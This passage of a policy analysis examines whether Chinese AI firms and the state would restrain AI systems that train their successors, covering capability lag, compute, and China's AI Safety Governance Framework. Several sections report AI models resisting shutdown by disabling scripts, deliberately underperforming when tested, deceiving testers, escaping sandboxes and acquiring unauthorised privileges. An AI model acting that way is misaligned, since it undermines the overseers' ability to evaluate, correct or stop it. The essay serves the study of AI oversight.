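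This argument is convincing. MiniMax's loop would have been just as significant if the company had called it quality control. Likewise, a Chinese company that never mentions RSI has not necessarily decided against it.

Qian's point about names has dated quickly. The examples end in early 2026, and since then MiniMax has published a post about self-evolution, Z.ai has sought money for self-training, and Tang has talked openly about RSI. Chinese companies may have had little incentive to use this language before, but two of them now have shareholders who reward it, and it has also become easier to hold them to what they say.

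### The slower path through robots

Qian also claims that many Chinese scientists expect AI systems to improve themselves through contact with the physical world. American laboratories mostly hope that AI systems will improve by writing better software. In the Chinese approach, a model learns from images and sound as well as text, learns to predict how its surroundings will respond to an action, and then acts through a robot. The results go back into its training.

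Zhang Peng described such a loop before Z.ai's stock market listing. He would first build a "brain" that understands language and images, then give it hands and feet so that it could try things and learn from the results. Andrew Yao, who signed the scientists' red line, considers robots crucial for AI to understand the physical world. Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, places physical interaction at the final stage of AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, argues that AI cannot sustain a self-improvement loop using a fixed stock of data, because that data contains only what people have already expressed. He thinks AI that works in the physical world would eventually build its own training infrastructure and upgrade its own design.

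This would almost certainly be slower. A robot that needs two minutes to fold a shirt can fold at most 720 in a day, while a program that can test a change to its code in one second can run 86,400 tests. Companies can buy more robots, and Chinese local governments have paid for training centres with hundreds of them. But robots wear out, and people have to pick up what they drop.

Wu imagines every physical interaction adjusting the model a little. Although his robots would learn more slowly, there would still be too many small changes for a person to approve each one, as there would be at Level 4 of the Shanghai road map.

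Also, some of the people who favour this path do not train the leading models. Qian himself says that Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot are all investing heavily in coding agents. DeepSeek has shown no clear interest in robots, and Zhang Peng's company is pursuing both routes. Even Andrew Yao thinks that large models will remain the core of later advances. None of these companies has given up on self-improving software because of a belief in robots.

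### Restraint, or a different theory and less compute

None of these companies has announced that it will hold back, either by choosing not to automate a decisive step that it could automate or by promising to wait until some condition is met. MiniMax's researchers still make the critical decisions, but the company presents this as a stage on the way to full autonomy.

Some prominent Chinese figures seem uninterested in pursuing AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, argues that China should use AI to solve practical problems of development and leave AGI to the Americans. Gong Ke, who heads an institute on China's AI strategy, also puts spreading useful AI ahead of pursuing AGI. If every developer thought this way, China would hold back from self-training without any agreement. But this attitude would be an unreliable restraint, because self-training also promises the cheaper and better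 products that both men want.

A shortage of computing power probably explains part of the preference for robots. Qian suggests that Chinese researchers have an incentive to favour theories of AGI in which computing power matters less and China's factories matter more. Qian thinks sincere belief and government priorities also play a part, and these influences are hard for outsiders to separate. Seeing what the same companies did with many more chips would help. Z.ai offers partial evidence, because when it raised $5 billion it put computing power and self-training under the same heading.

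If Chinese negotiators sincerely believe that software alone will not lead to AGI, a joint limit could still be easier to reach, because they would give up little by agreeing that a person must approve every large training run. Z.ai and MiniMax would give up more, and would probably tell the government so. The agreement would also have to cover models that learn continuously through robots. Otherwise, the Americans could fairly complain that it restricted their route to self-improvement but not the Chinese one.

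## How far Chinese models trail the American frontier

Z.ai's and MiniMax's plans for models that train themselves threaten the American lead only if the two companies are fairly close behind. Evaluators measure that distance by capability lag, the time between a leading American model reaching a level of performance and a Chinese model matching it. Most estimates of the lag for Chinese models released in 2026 are between four and eight months.

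Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Its *Open-weight models* lists newer results on particular skills. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers the same two models but tests only hacking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), published on a personal website, calculates a lag from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

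| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models, on the ECI | 7 months on average since 2023 (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, in five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, on the ECI | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models, on the Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
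| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models, on hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, on reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, on hacking only | 6 to 7 months |

OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer used up about a ninth of a four-month lead. A year-long halt would be longer than any estimate of the American lead for 2026. Chinese developers are therefore close enough to matter in a long halt, but not in the short pauses that companies have tried so far.

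### Why the figures differ

Some of the spread comes from how people calculate the lag. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that one can count from the American model scoring just above it, the one just below, or a smooth trend line.

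The size of the gap depends heavily on which American model is used for comparison in the case of Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026. It scored 151.6 on the ECI, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). K2.6 was more than eight months behind GPT-5 but five months behind Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the top score would have risen from GPT-5's 150.0 to 151.6 by mid-September 2025, which puts K2.6 seven months behind.

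Epoch AI's four-month figure depends on a generous rule. Epoch recalculates the scores many times using random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. Four months is therefore roughly how long it takes before we can no longer be confident that the closed model is better. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months, which is closer to the time it needs to match the closed model.

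That figure also compares open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States. The two comparisons give similar results because, as Epoch AI points out, nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight while the American frontier is closed. The results could differ if a Chinese company kept its best model closed. There was little sign of this in the spring, when Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1, below K2.6.

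The choice of tests matters more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with American models that were two months old. CAISI, which included unpublished tests, found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On three sets of competition mathematics, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97%, close to GPT-5.5's 96 to 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

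A natural explanation is that Chinese developers tune their models to public tests. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) suspects Moonshot of doing this with Kimi K3, which he finds brittle despite its very strong scores. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, but others have found the same pattern. *How far behind are open models*, by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

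Tuning is probably not the whole explanation. The mathematics tests are too easy to separate the best models, which all score above 90%. V4 Pro also did badly on a hard hacking test that CAISI has made public, scoring 32% to GPT-5.5's 71%. So it seems weaker at difficult tasks with many steps, whether or not its developer could have seen them beforehand.

Testers can exaggerate the gap too. The WeirdML team warns that people who run private tests often access Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions. CAISI avoided this problem by running the published weights on cloud servers it controlled, and it checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own results.

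CAISI has an interest in the answer, because its parent agency, NIST, describes it as central to efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". However, CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and in July it estimated a shorter lag for GLM-5.2 than it had for DeepSeek. I would not dismiss the eight-month figure, but it applies to one model in the spring.

An eight-month lag can mean a large difference in performance. CAISI estimates an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each task. On its scale, 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

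Gaps given as percentages look much smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a 2.7% difference between the top American and Chinese models, citing Stanford's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. Converting these percentages into months requires knowing how quickly the scores rise, and a few percent near the top of a test can take a long time to gain.

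### Models nobody outside has seen, and models trained on other models

All of these figures come from models that outsiders could test. Leading closed developers do not always release their best models, as Epoch AI acknowledges, so the measured lag may be too short. If an American company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company waits one month and releases its equivalent six months after the American release, the Chinese company is eight months behind. Automated research happens inside companies, so this internal lag matters more for successor training, and outsiders know much less about it.

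Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another complication. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests it as a possible reason for K3's weakness at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, running its own code on the target. The best American models did so in about 20 cases.

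Distillation could produce this pattern because American companies block much of the hacking help that a copier would need to collect. But K3 could also be weak at hacking because hacking is hard, and the scores alone are not enough to tell whether distillation is the cause.

If distillation explains much of China's progress, today's lag is a poor guide to what would happen during an American pause. Chinese companies could nearly catch up by distilling the models already on the market, but they would then have nothing better to copy. They might take much longer to pull ahead than they took to catch up. An American company that kept automating its research but stopped selling its best models would also give them less to learn from.

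### Converting a lag into a date for automated research

At 14 ECI points a year, a four-month lag equals a little under 5 points. But Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points between open-weight and closed models, or almost seven months at that rate. Most of the discrepancy comes from Epoch AI's generous rule for what counts as catching up. The stricter six-month lag equals 7 points, which is closer to the measured gap, so it is better for converting between points and months.

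Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. If UK AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months also applied to automated research, a Chinese company would reach the same level between December 2026 and March 2027. With CAISI's estimate of eight months, it would do so in April 2027.

These dates deserve little weight. UK AISI itself says that its hacking results are not evidence about other abilities. The 26% is Anthropic's own estimate of how its staff and models divide the work, not a score on a test that anyone could give to GLM-5.3, so it depends on how the company is organised as well as on how good Claude is. A Chinese company with an equally good model could have a lower share because its engineers did not yet trust it.

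The share has also risen too quickly to estimate well from a lag in months. Anthropic's figure was below 1% in February and had reached a quarter by August, so a company exactly six months behind would still have been below 1% in August. An error of two months in the lag could therefore greatly change our estimate of how much research a Chinese model is doing.

Research projects are long, and Chinese models seem to fall further behind on long tasks. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking exercises but nearly seven on the simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that attack, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then. UK AISI treats these simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it cannot tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked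 hacking skill or because it could not keep working effectively for that long. The second problem would hold back research agents too.

A model that trails the frontier can still be useful in a laboratory. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's business grow so fast. Much of AI research consists of such tasks, so Chinese companies could probably automate a good deal of it with their current models if they had the computers to run the experiments.

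### Computing power and chips

Chinese developers have trained their models with far less computing power than their American rivals. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-5, roughly eleven times what Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10²⁴). Z.ai used even less for GLM-4.7, about 4.4 × 10²⁴. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.

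Extra computing power has not always produced a better model. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's Grok 4 used 86 times as much as Moonshot's K2.5, yet it scored slightly lower. Epoch AI calls its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but even if they were several times too high, the American models would still have used more than K2.5. Moonshot could have made up for using less computing power through better methods, distillation, or coming later, when more of the useful methods were public.

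Automated research could make the shortage of computing power harder to work around. A follower can skip experiments whose results others have published, but a company trying to find a better way to train models has to run its own. A company with a tenth of the computing power would need ten times as long to run the 500 experiments that the engineer's agents run before choosing a successor, or could run only 50 in the same time. It could experiment on smaller models, but the results might not carry over to full-sized ones.

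A Chinese company could probably afford plenty of agents to propose experiments, but it would struggle to run enough of those experiments. UK AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Prices are an imperfect guide to the chips a model uses, and a cheaper agent saves less money if it fails more often.

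The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has changed the rules several times. All measurements of the lag in 2026 were made under some version of these controls, so we cannot tell from the results how close Chinese companies would be without them. Looser controls would probably help with automated research more than with ordinary model building, because Chinese developers have already built good models on a small budget. The number of chips one company can spare from serving customers to run experiments matters more here than the national total.

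### What a follower would want

A country that is behind has reasons both to accept a limit and to refuse one. Suppose a Chinese company is six months behind an American one, which is about 7 ECI points at the recent pace. The American company then builds a system that doubles its rate of progress. Six months later, the Chinese company has gained 7 points and can build such a system too, but the American company has gained 14, so the gap has grown to 14 points. If both then advance at double speed, the gap stays at 14 points.

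The Chinese company is still six months behind, but its gap in ability has doubled. So if AI research were speeding up, a stable lag in months would not show that China was keeping up. If the Chinese company chose not to automate, it would fall another 14 points behind every year.

This is a strong reason for a follower to automate as soon as it can, and it fits Tang Jie's worry about American self-training.

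The same example shows why a follower might want a joint limit. If both sides gave up automated successor training before the American company built its system, the gap would stay at 7 points instead of doubling. The limit would also rule out a method that favours whichever side has more chips. China's large supply of engineers would matter more if people still had to do the important work.

But if the 7-point gap never closes, China stays in second place, and its leaders could see the limit as a way to keep it there. How reasonable that suspicion is depends on what the limit covers. A ban on all large training runs would keep the ranking as it is, while a rule that a person must approve the decisive steps would still let a Chinese company overtake by ordinary means. A cap on model capability would favour China, because American developers would reach it first and have to wait. An American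 government would probably dislike a cap for the same reason.

As the follower, China would also have trouble checking that the American side was keeping an agreement. Americans can download most leading Chinese models and test them, as CAISI does, but the Chinese side can test only the models American companies release, not the ones they use internally. It might reasonably fear that an American company had already automated its research and was offering a pause to stop others from doing the same. China would probably want inspections inside American laboratories, or more access to chips, before it believed the offer. Washington would find it hard to grant more access to chips, because that could shorten the lead that lets the United States pause without falling behind.

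These incentives apply less well to companies than to countries. Z.ai competes with Moonshot and DeepSeek as well as OpenAI, and would gain from automating before its Chinese rivals even if every American company stopped. An agreement between American and Chinese companies would have to include all the serious Chinese developers, or those that joined would fall behind those that didn't. The Chinese government could solve that problem by limiting all of them, if it had the legal power and wanted to use it.

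## The state's AI Safety Governance Framework and its legal powers over training

On 14 September 2026 a Chinese standards committee known as TC260 warned in version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework that AI was starting to improve itself recursively. TC260 writes national technical standards for cybersecurity, and it prepared the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement, lists research institutes, companies and one of the CAC's technical centres among the drafters.

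The framework is guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. But regulators have turned parts of an earlier version into rules. A rule from the CAC would apply to Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek alike, which would solve the problem of one Chinese developer holding back while its domestic rivals carried on.

### The warning and the "first priority"

TC260 addresses recursive self-improvement in one sentence of the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). It writes that AI already shows a tendency to accelerate itself, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve on their own. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what people can foresee and control.

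MiniMax and Z.ai present self-training as a selling point, but TC260, a body under the CAC, describes the same trend as a possible threat to human control. TC260 does not call for any action in that sentence.

Principle 1.5, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control, bears most directly on the danger. TC260 calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always remains under human control, a phrase Xi Jinping had used in July. It identifies uncontrolled behavior by agents as a prominent risk and wants international agreement on how to govern it. The principle does not specify who should exercise control or when, so an engineer who had approved only a budget could claim to have been in control throughout.

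TC260 also calls promoting innovation the "first priority". In the same passage, it gives development and security equal weight and makes preventing risk both the starting point and the goal of governance. A reader could cite the passage in support of almost any policy. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) uses very similar wording, so the emphasis on innovation is not a reaction to the American debate about slowing down.

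Regulators can usually pursue innovation and safety together, for example by asking companies to test their products. This is harder with successor training, because requiring people to approve the decisive steps would slow the research that TC260 wants to encourage. Officials who decide to intervene anyway can cite the framework. Version 1.0 promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and people's legitimate rights, and Version 3.0 adds risks to human survival and development. The addition makes intervention in an extreme case easier to justify, but companies can still assume that anything officials have not restricted is allowed.

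TC260 also wants to give innovators room to make mistakes, through regulatory sandboxes in which companies try out new technology under supervision. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, the sandboxes have entry criteria for each sector and conditions under which a company is exempt from liability. Room for mistakes makes less sense for a model that trains its successor, which may inherit the mistake, than for a customer-service chatbot, which its developer can correct the next day.

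### What TC260 fears from models today

The list of risks in version 3.0 is more concrete than the principles. TC260 describes, under behaviour that departs from expectations, models that acquire system privileges and outside resources without permission, get round safeguards, deceive their testers, hide their capabilities and refuse instructions. A box gives examples of models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, others that recognised a test and deliberately did badly, and others that broke out of their test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores.

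The last example fits the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's models, though TC260 names no company. Chinese models have done similar things. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August.

These behaviours matter a great deal for successor training, although TC260 does not make the connection. For instance, a research agent that hides its abilities makes every human review less reliable. TC260 says that such behaviour challenges the effectiveness of safety evaluations and people's ability to interrupt a system.

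The framework comes closer to addressing self-training in its entry on synthetic data. TC260 warns that if developers repeatedly mix poorly checked synthetic data into training, errors and existing biases can accumulate and the model may get worse. Z.ai plans to have its models generate and clean training data, so this concern applies directly to its work. But TC260 treats it as a quality problem, so a developer that checked its synthetic data well would satisfy the concern even if it let models run the whole process.

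The same chapter lists the export controls of "certain countries" as a safety risk because they can cut off chips and software. Version 1.0 contained a similar entry. Washington sees chip controls as a way to make AI safer, or at least to keep a lead that leaves room for caution, whereas TC260 puts them in the same chapter as models that deceive their testers. If American negotiators proposed a joint limit on training that relied on stricter chip controls, Beijing would probably see it as adding to the danger.

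### Whether a person must approve a successor

The framework's preface, five principles and list of risks inherent in models, algorithms and data do not require a person to approve a system before it modifies itself or trains another. Such a rule would most naturally appear in section 5.1, the guidelines for developing models and algorithms. Neither the official announcement nor 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a longer state-media report on the framework, mentions one. Both are summaries, so the omission is only weak evidence that the framework has no such rule.

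The equivalent guidelines in version 2.0 included mechanisms for returning to an earlier version of a model, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Those mechanisms would help a developer whose new model turned out worse or dangerous, if somebody noticed in time, but they would not give anybody a say before the training started.

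Appendix 2, a framework for managing the risks of agents, is more useful. OhmyNews compares its requirements to personnel management. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person approves high-risk operations. When a company retires an agent, it has to withdraw the agent's credentials and stop any processes still running.

These requirements would do much to keep people in control of the agents that run 500 experiments. Separate identities would show which agent started each experiment. Agents with minimal permissions could run small experiments but would lack the credentials for a full-sized training run, so a person would have to give them access to the computers. If each full-sized run counted as a high-risk operation, the engineer would have to approve all five candidates. That is close to the looser reading of the human-approval rule that the scientists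 signed in Beijing. Clearing up leftover processes would also make it harder for a retired agent to leave copies of itself running.

The requirements would cover an AI system training its successor only if TC260 meant them for a developer's own research agents as well as for products, and regarded training a successor as high-risk. An agent that transfers money or deletes a hospital's records clearly calls for human approval, but one that starts another training run on the developer's computers may seem to be doing routine work.

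The risk grades in Appendix 1 could help to settle this. Version 3.0 sorts risks into five levels, and under principle 1.2 the grade depends on where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. An in-house research agent would rate as high-risk on intelligence, but perhaps only 300 people would use it. A chatbot with 100 million users would rate far higher on scale. Unless intelligence alone can put a system in the top level, the grading may underrate the systems that matter most for successor training.

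### How the wording changed in three versions

Version 1.0 listed loss of control last among its ethical risks, as a distant possibility. The Straits Times reports that the 2025 version added the idea of a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, after which an AI system might gather resources, copy itself and seek power. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that an appendix to that version put loss of control at the top of its principles for trustworthy AI. Version 3.0 adds behaviour that testers have already seen.

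| Version | Loss of control | Self-improvement | Role for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2024) | A future risk: AI might gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control | Absent from the list of future dangers, which does include self-replication | Emergency controls for AI in key sectors |
| 2.0 (September 2025) | The same scenario after a sudden leap in intelligence, and a new principle on preventing loss of control | Perhaps implied by the leap | People keep the final decision at critical stages, with circuit breakers for extreme situations |
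| 3.0 (September 2026) | Also current behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, deceiving testers and escaping test environments | Named in the preface as a tendency already visible | AI always stays under human control, and a person signs off on agents' high-risk operations |

The state is clearly taking the danger more seriously. In two years, the Framework has gone from not mentioning self-improvement, to warning of a leap in capability without stating a cause, to naming self-improvement as a concern. The rules for people have also become more specific, though the most specific ones cover what agents do, and any limits on training have to be inferred.

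Official bodies disagree about how urgent the risk is. In November 2025, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published an AI safety report that ranked loss of control over AI with general human-level abilities as a "medium-low priority", according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The report judged that the harm would be very severe but was unlikely soon, and that the technology was immature. It still recommended long-term monitoring. TC260 published its warning ten months later, after a summer of incidents, and CAICT might rank the risk higher now. But the two bodies answer to different parts of the government, and a company hoping to avoid new limits could cite CAICT's report against TC260's warning.

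### From guidance to binding rules

Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, said in a state television interview that the framework is not compulsory but that regulators can use it to judge companies (transcript in 华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). A company that falls short might therefore have trouble with officials even if it has broken no rule. Wen also expects companies that follow the framework to gain users' trust.

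Labelling is the best example of the framework's guidance turning into formal standards. Version 1.0 called for standards and regulations on labelling AI-generated content. In January 2025, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to put the framework into practice. Sheehan and Singer report that some of the labelling standards were final and in effect by October 2025, about thirteen months after version 1.0.

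The clause just before the one on labelling in version 1.0 would matter more for successor training. In it, TC260 proposed that developers register AI systems above some threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, and ensure their safety at every stage from design and research to use. The scientists in Beijing had asked for something similar in March 2024. Sheehan and Singer report less progress on this proposal than on labelling. Labels help the Party control what people read and see, which Sheehan and Singer identify as the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far. A register of powerful models serves a different purpose, which has not yet produced much binding regulation, so the warning about self-improvement may not lead to binding rules as the labelling clause did.

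Agents are a more promising example because officials are already writing rules for them. In May 2026 the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that the policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and that under it users should know about the decisions an agent makes on its own and keep the final say. China has started drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, says would be the world's first.

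A mandatory standard could make human sign-off binding, but sign-off by the user would not necessarily limit successor training. Giving users the final say protects, for example, a family booking a holiday through an agent that someone else developed. But when a company's own agents train its next model, the company is both developer and user, so it could approve everything in advance. To limit successor training, the standard would have to list the operations that need separate approval and include the training of a full-sized model.

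Checking would be difficult too. A researcher at one of the institutes that drafted version 3.0 told state media that the framework's assessment system combines companies' own evaluations, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. That structure is sensible and potentially stricter than what American companies face. But an official at the CAC's technical centre said in the same report that regular professional testing still had gaps in areas such as contaminated training data, hidden weaknesses in open-source components and safety guardrails. A regulator still catching up on these will probably need time to become able to tell whether a person understood a training run before approving it.

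### What could stop a training run today

Suppose the CAC learned that a developer's agents were designing and training a successor without anyone approving the decisive steps.

China's best-known AI rules would be of little use for controlling whether AI systems train their successors. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. Companies that do offer it to the public must use lawful training data, and many need a security assessment before launch, which gives the CAC strong control over products. But a company could use each model internally to train the next for several generations before the measures applied to any of them.

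China revised its Cybersecurity Law in late 2025 to mention AI, but *AI Safety in China* describes the revision as a policy signal that creates no new binding obligations for AI developers. The revision follows China's habit of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law. In September 2025, TC260 published guidelines for classifying and responding to AI security incidents. Officials could use them if the agents attacked an outside system, but a training run that went smoothly would not look like an incident.

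A general AI law could give the government the power it lacks. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for one in 2023. Later legislative plans were vaguer and showed no urgency about it. But in August 2026 a foreign ministry official said that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. Groups of legal scholars have written their own drafts.

Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one of those drafts, has made the strongest proposal for stopping development. In a 2025 journal essay, he argued that the State Council should have explicit authority to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies. He cites leading scientists who fear that a misaligned superintelligent system could threaten human survival. He wants strict criteria to prevent officials from abusing the power. He sees it as a step to take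 after China passes a comprehensive law, which would cover training as well as deployment.

If Zhou's proposal became law, it would reach further into a company's research than any rule that now binds American developers. But the fact that he argues for a power to suspend suggests that the State Council does not clearly have one. He also admits that Chinese legal scholars do not agree that the country needs a comprehensive law now. The power would be for emergencies, and would not by itself require developers to get approval for ordinary training runs.

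The export controls of October 2026 address a different problem, though they look tougher. Officials led by the commerce ministry had been meeting companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. In July, Trivium China (2026) reported that regulators were also consulting chip firms. The controls were out by the end of October, and AI Safety in China described them as "not the end of open weight".

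Export controls apply when a technology leaves the country. They could stop a company from publishing a dangerous model or sharing a training method with a foreign partner, but the company could still use both at home. Strict controls might even make internal use more attractive, since a developer that cannot sell a model abroad can still use it for AI research. The controls could help indirectly if enforcing them required officials to identify the country's most capable models, because officials would then know which few companies to watch.

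That leaves informal pressure, which would probably work fastest. Officials could call Z.ai's chief executive the same day they learned about the run. The company's staff and computers are in China, it needs permission to offer its products there, and it may hope for state contracts or help with chips. It would be very surprising if Z.ai refused a clear instruction to stop on the grounds that no law covered the case. The American government's informal power over OpenAI is much weaker, though not negligible.

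The government would first have to learn about the run, and none of the rules just described makes a company report that its agents have taken over the decisive steps. A company that expected an order to stop would have little reason to volunteer this information. China has also not proposed the independent monitors inside AI companies that Anthropic has called for. Officials might hear through personal contacts or from worried employees, or they might read about the run in a stock exchange filing, as they could have done with Z.ai's plan. Supervision that relies on these channels would be haphazard, even though TC260 says the technology may be escaping human foresight.

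### CnAISDA and the new organisation in Shanghai

Foreign officials who ask which body is in charge of these questions may be directed to CnAISDA, the association that represents China's AI safety institutions abroad. But CnAISDA writes no rules and has no authority to inspect a company, fine it or stop a training run. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American CAISI are not regulators either, but both test leading models themselves, which CnAISDA does not appear set up to do.

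The members who signed the scientists' red line on self-improvement can bring the idea to officials, but the CAC or another ministry would have to turn it into a rule.

Even CnAISDA's diplomatic role may be shrinking. Geopolitechs predicted in September 2025 that a new international body would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance, while the CAC would keep to its domestic system. The World AI Cooperation Organization was founded in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 member countries. TC260 names it in version 3.0 as a platform for international cooperation, but Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes its purpose as helping developing countries to close the "intelligence gap". An organisation that exists to spread AI is poorly suited to hosting an agreement to limit it, particularly if some of the countries with the most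 advanced laboratories are not members.

### A state that can act quickly, and rules that stop at the laboratory door

On one view, the absence of a law matters little because the Chinese state can impose limits quickly once it decides to. The export controls support this view, since they went from closed-door talks to published rules in under five months, and a new version of the framework has come out every September. Schaefer, who leads research on technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, sees Beijing tightening regulation and willing to slow model releases. She places both in a decade-long contest over who owns the AI technology that developing countries rely on, and on that view a delay of a few months does little harm.

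Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* suggests that a major security incident could make Beijing reconsider open-weight releases. If an AI system's attack on Chinese infrastructure led it to do so, the government might well limit automated research too.

The other view rests on the current scope of the rules, which mostly cover what companies offer to the public and what agents do to their users. They largely leave internal training to the companies. Sheehan and Singer concluded in 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk in both rhetoric and practice, and the plans of Z.ai and MiniMax since then suggest that companies have not felt much pressure to keep people in charge of every training run. Neither company hid its plans, so officials have had the chance to object.

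These views are compatible because the first is about what the state could do and the second is about what it does, which matters more for unilateral restraint. The government has warned about self-improvement but, judging by its published rules, has not stopped anyone from pursuing it. Z.ai raised money for its self-training system the same month TC260 published its warning.

The state's capacity matters much more for conditional restraint. An American president who agreed to limit successor training would need a law or the voluntary cooperation of several rival companies, whereas China's leaders could probably make all the serious Chinese developers comply within weeks. Conditional restraint has some support among experts close to the CAC. In November 2025, Zeng Yi, one of the Beijing signatories, co-led a report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. The report proposed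 international emergency procedures under which countries would suspend risky experiments and stop deploying models when they identified a catastrophic risk. AI Safety in China cautions that official summaries of the main sessions hardly mentioned AI, so the proposal was more the experts' idea than the leadership's.

Relying on the state alone is risky because its standards take time. The labels took about thirteen months to go from guidance to standards in force. At the recent pace, the best American models gain about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in that time, roughly twice the gap between the two countries. Anthropic estimates that Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research to leading a quarter of it in less than half that time. If a Chinese company automated its research that quickly, an ordinary standard would arrive too late. An order from China's top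 leaders would be quick enough, but someone would have to recognise the danger first, and successor training that is going well causes no accident to alert them.

Trivium China suggests, with the government's handling of COVID-19 in mind, that Beijing would not share what had happened after a serious AI incident. It might then stop a Chinese company's dangerous training run without telling Washington, which would keep assuming that the run had continued. American companies would have no reason to slow down in return, even though the Chinese side had already shown the restraint they were asking for.

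A duty to report would address part of this. If the mandatory standard for agents required developers to record who approved each full-sized training run, and to report any run that nobody approved, Chinese officials would know when to use their power. They would also have records to show an inspector if China and the United States ever agreed to check on each other.

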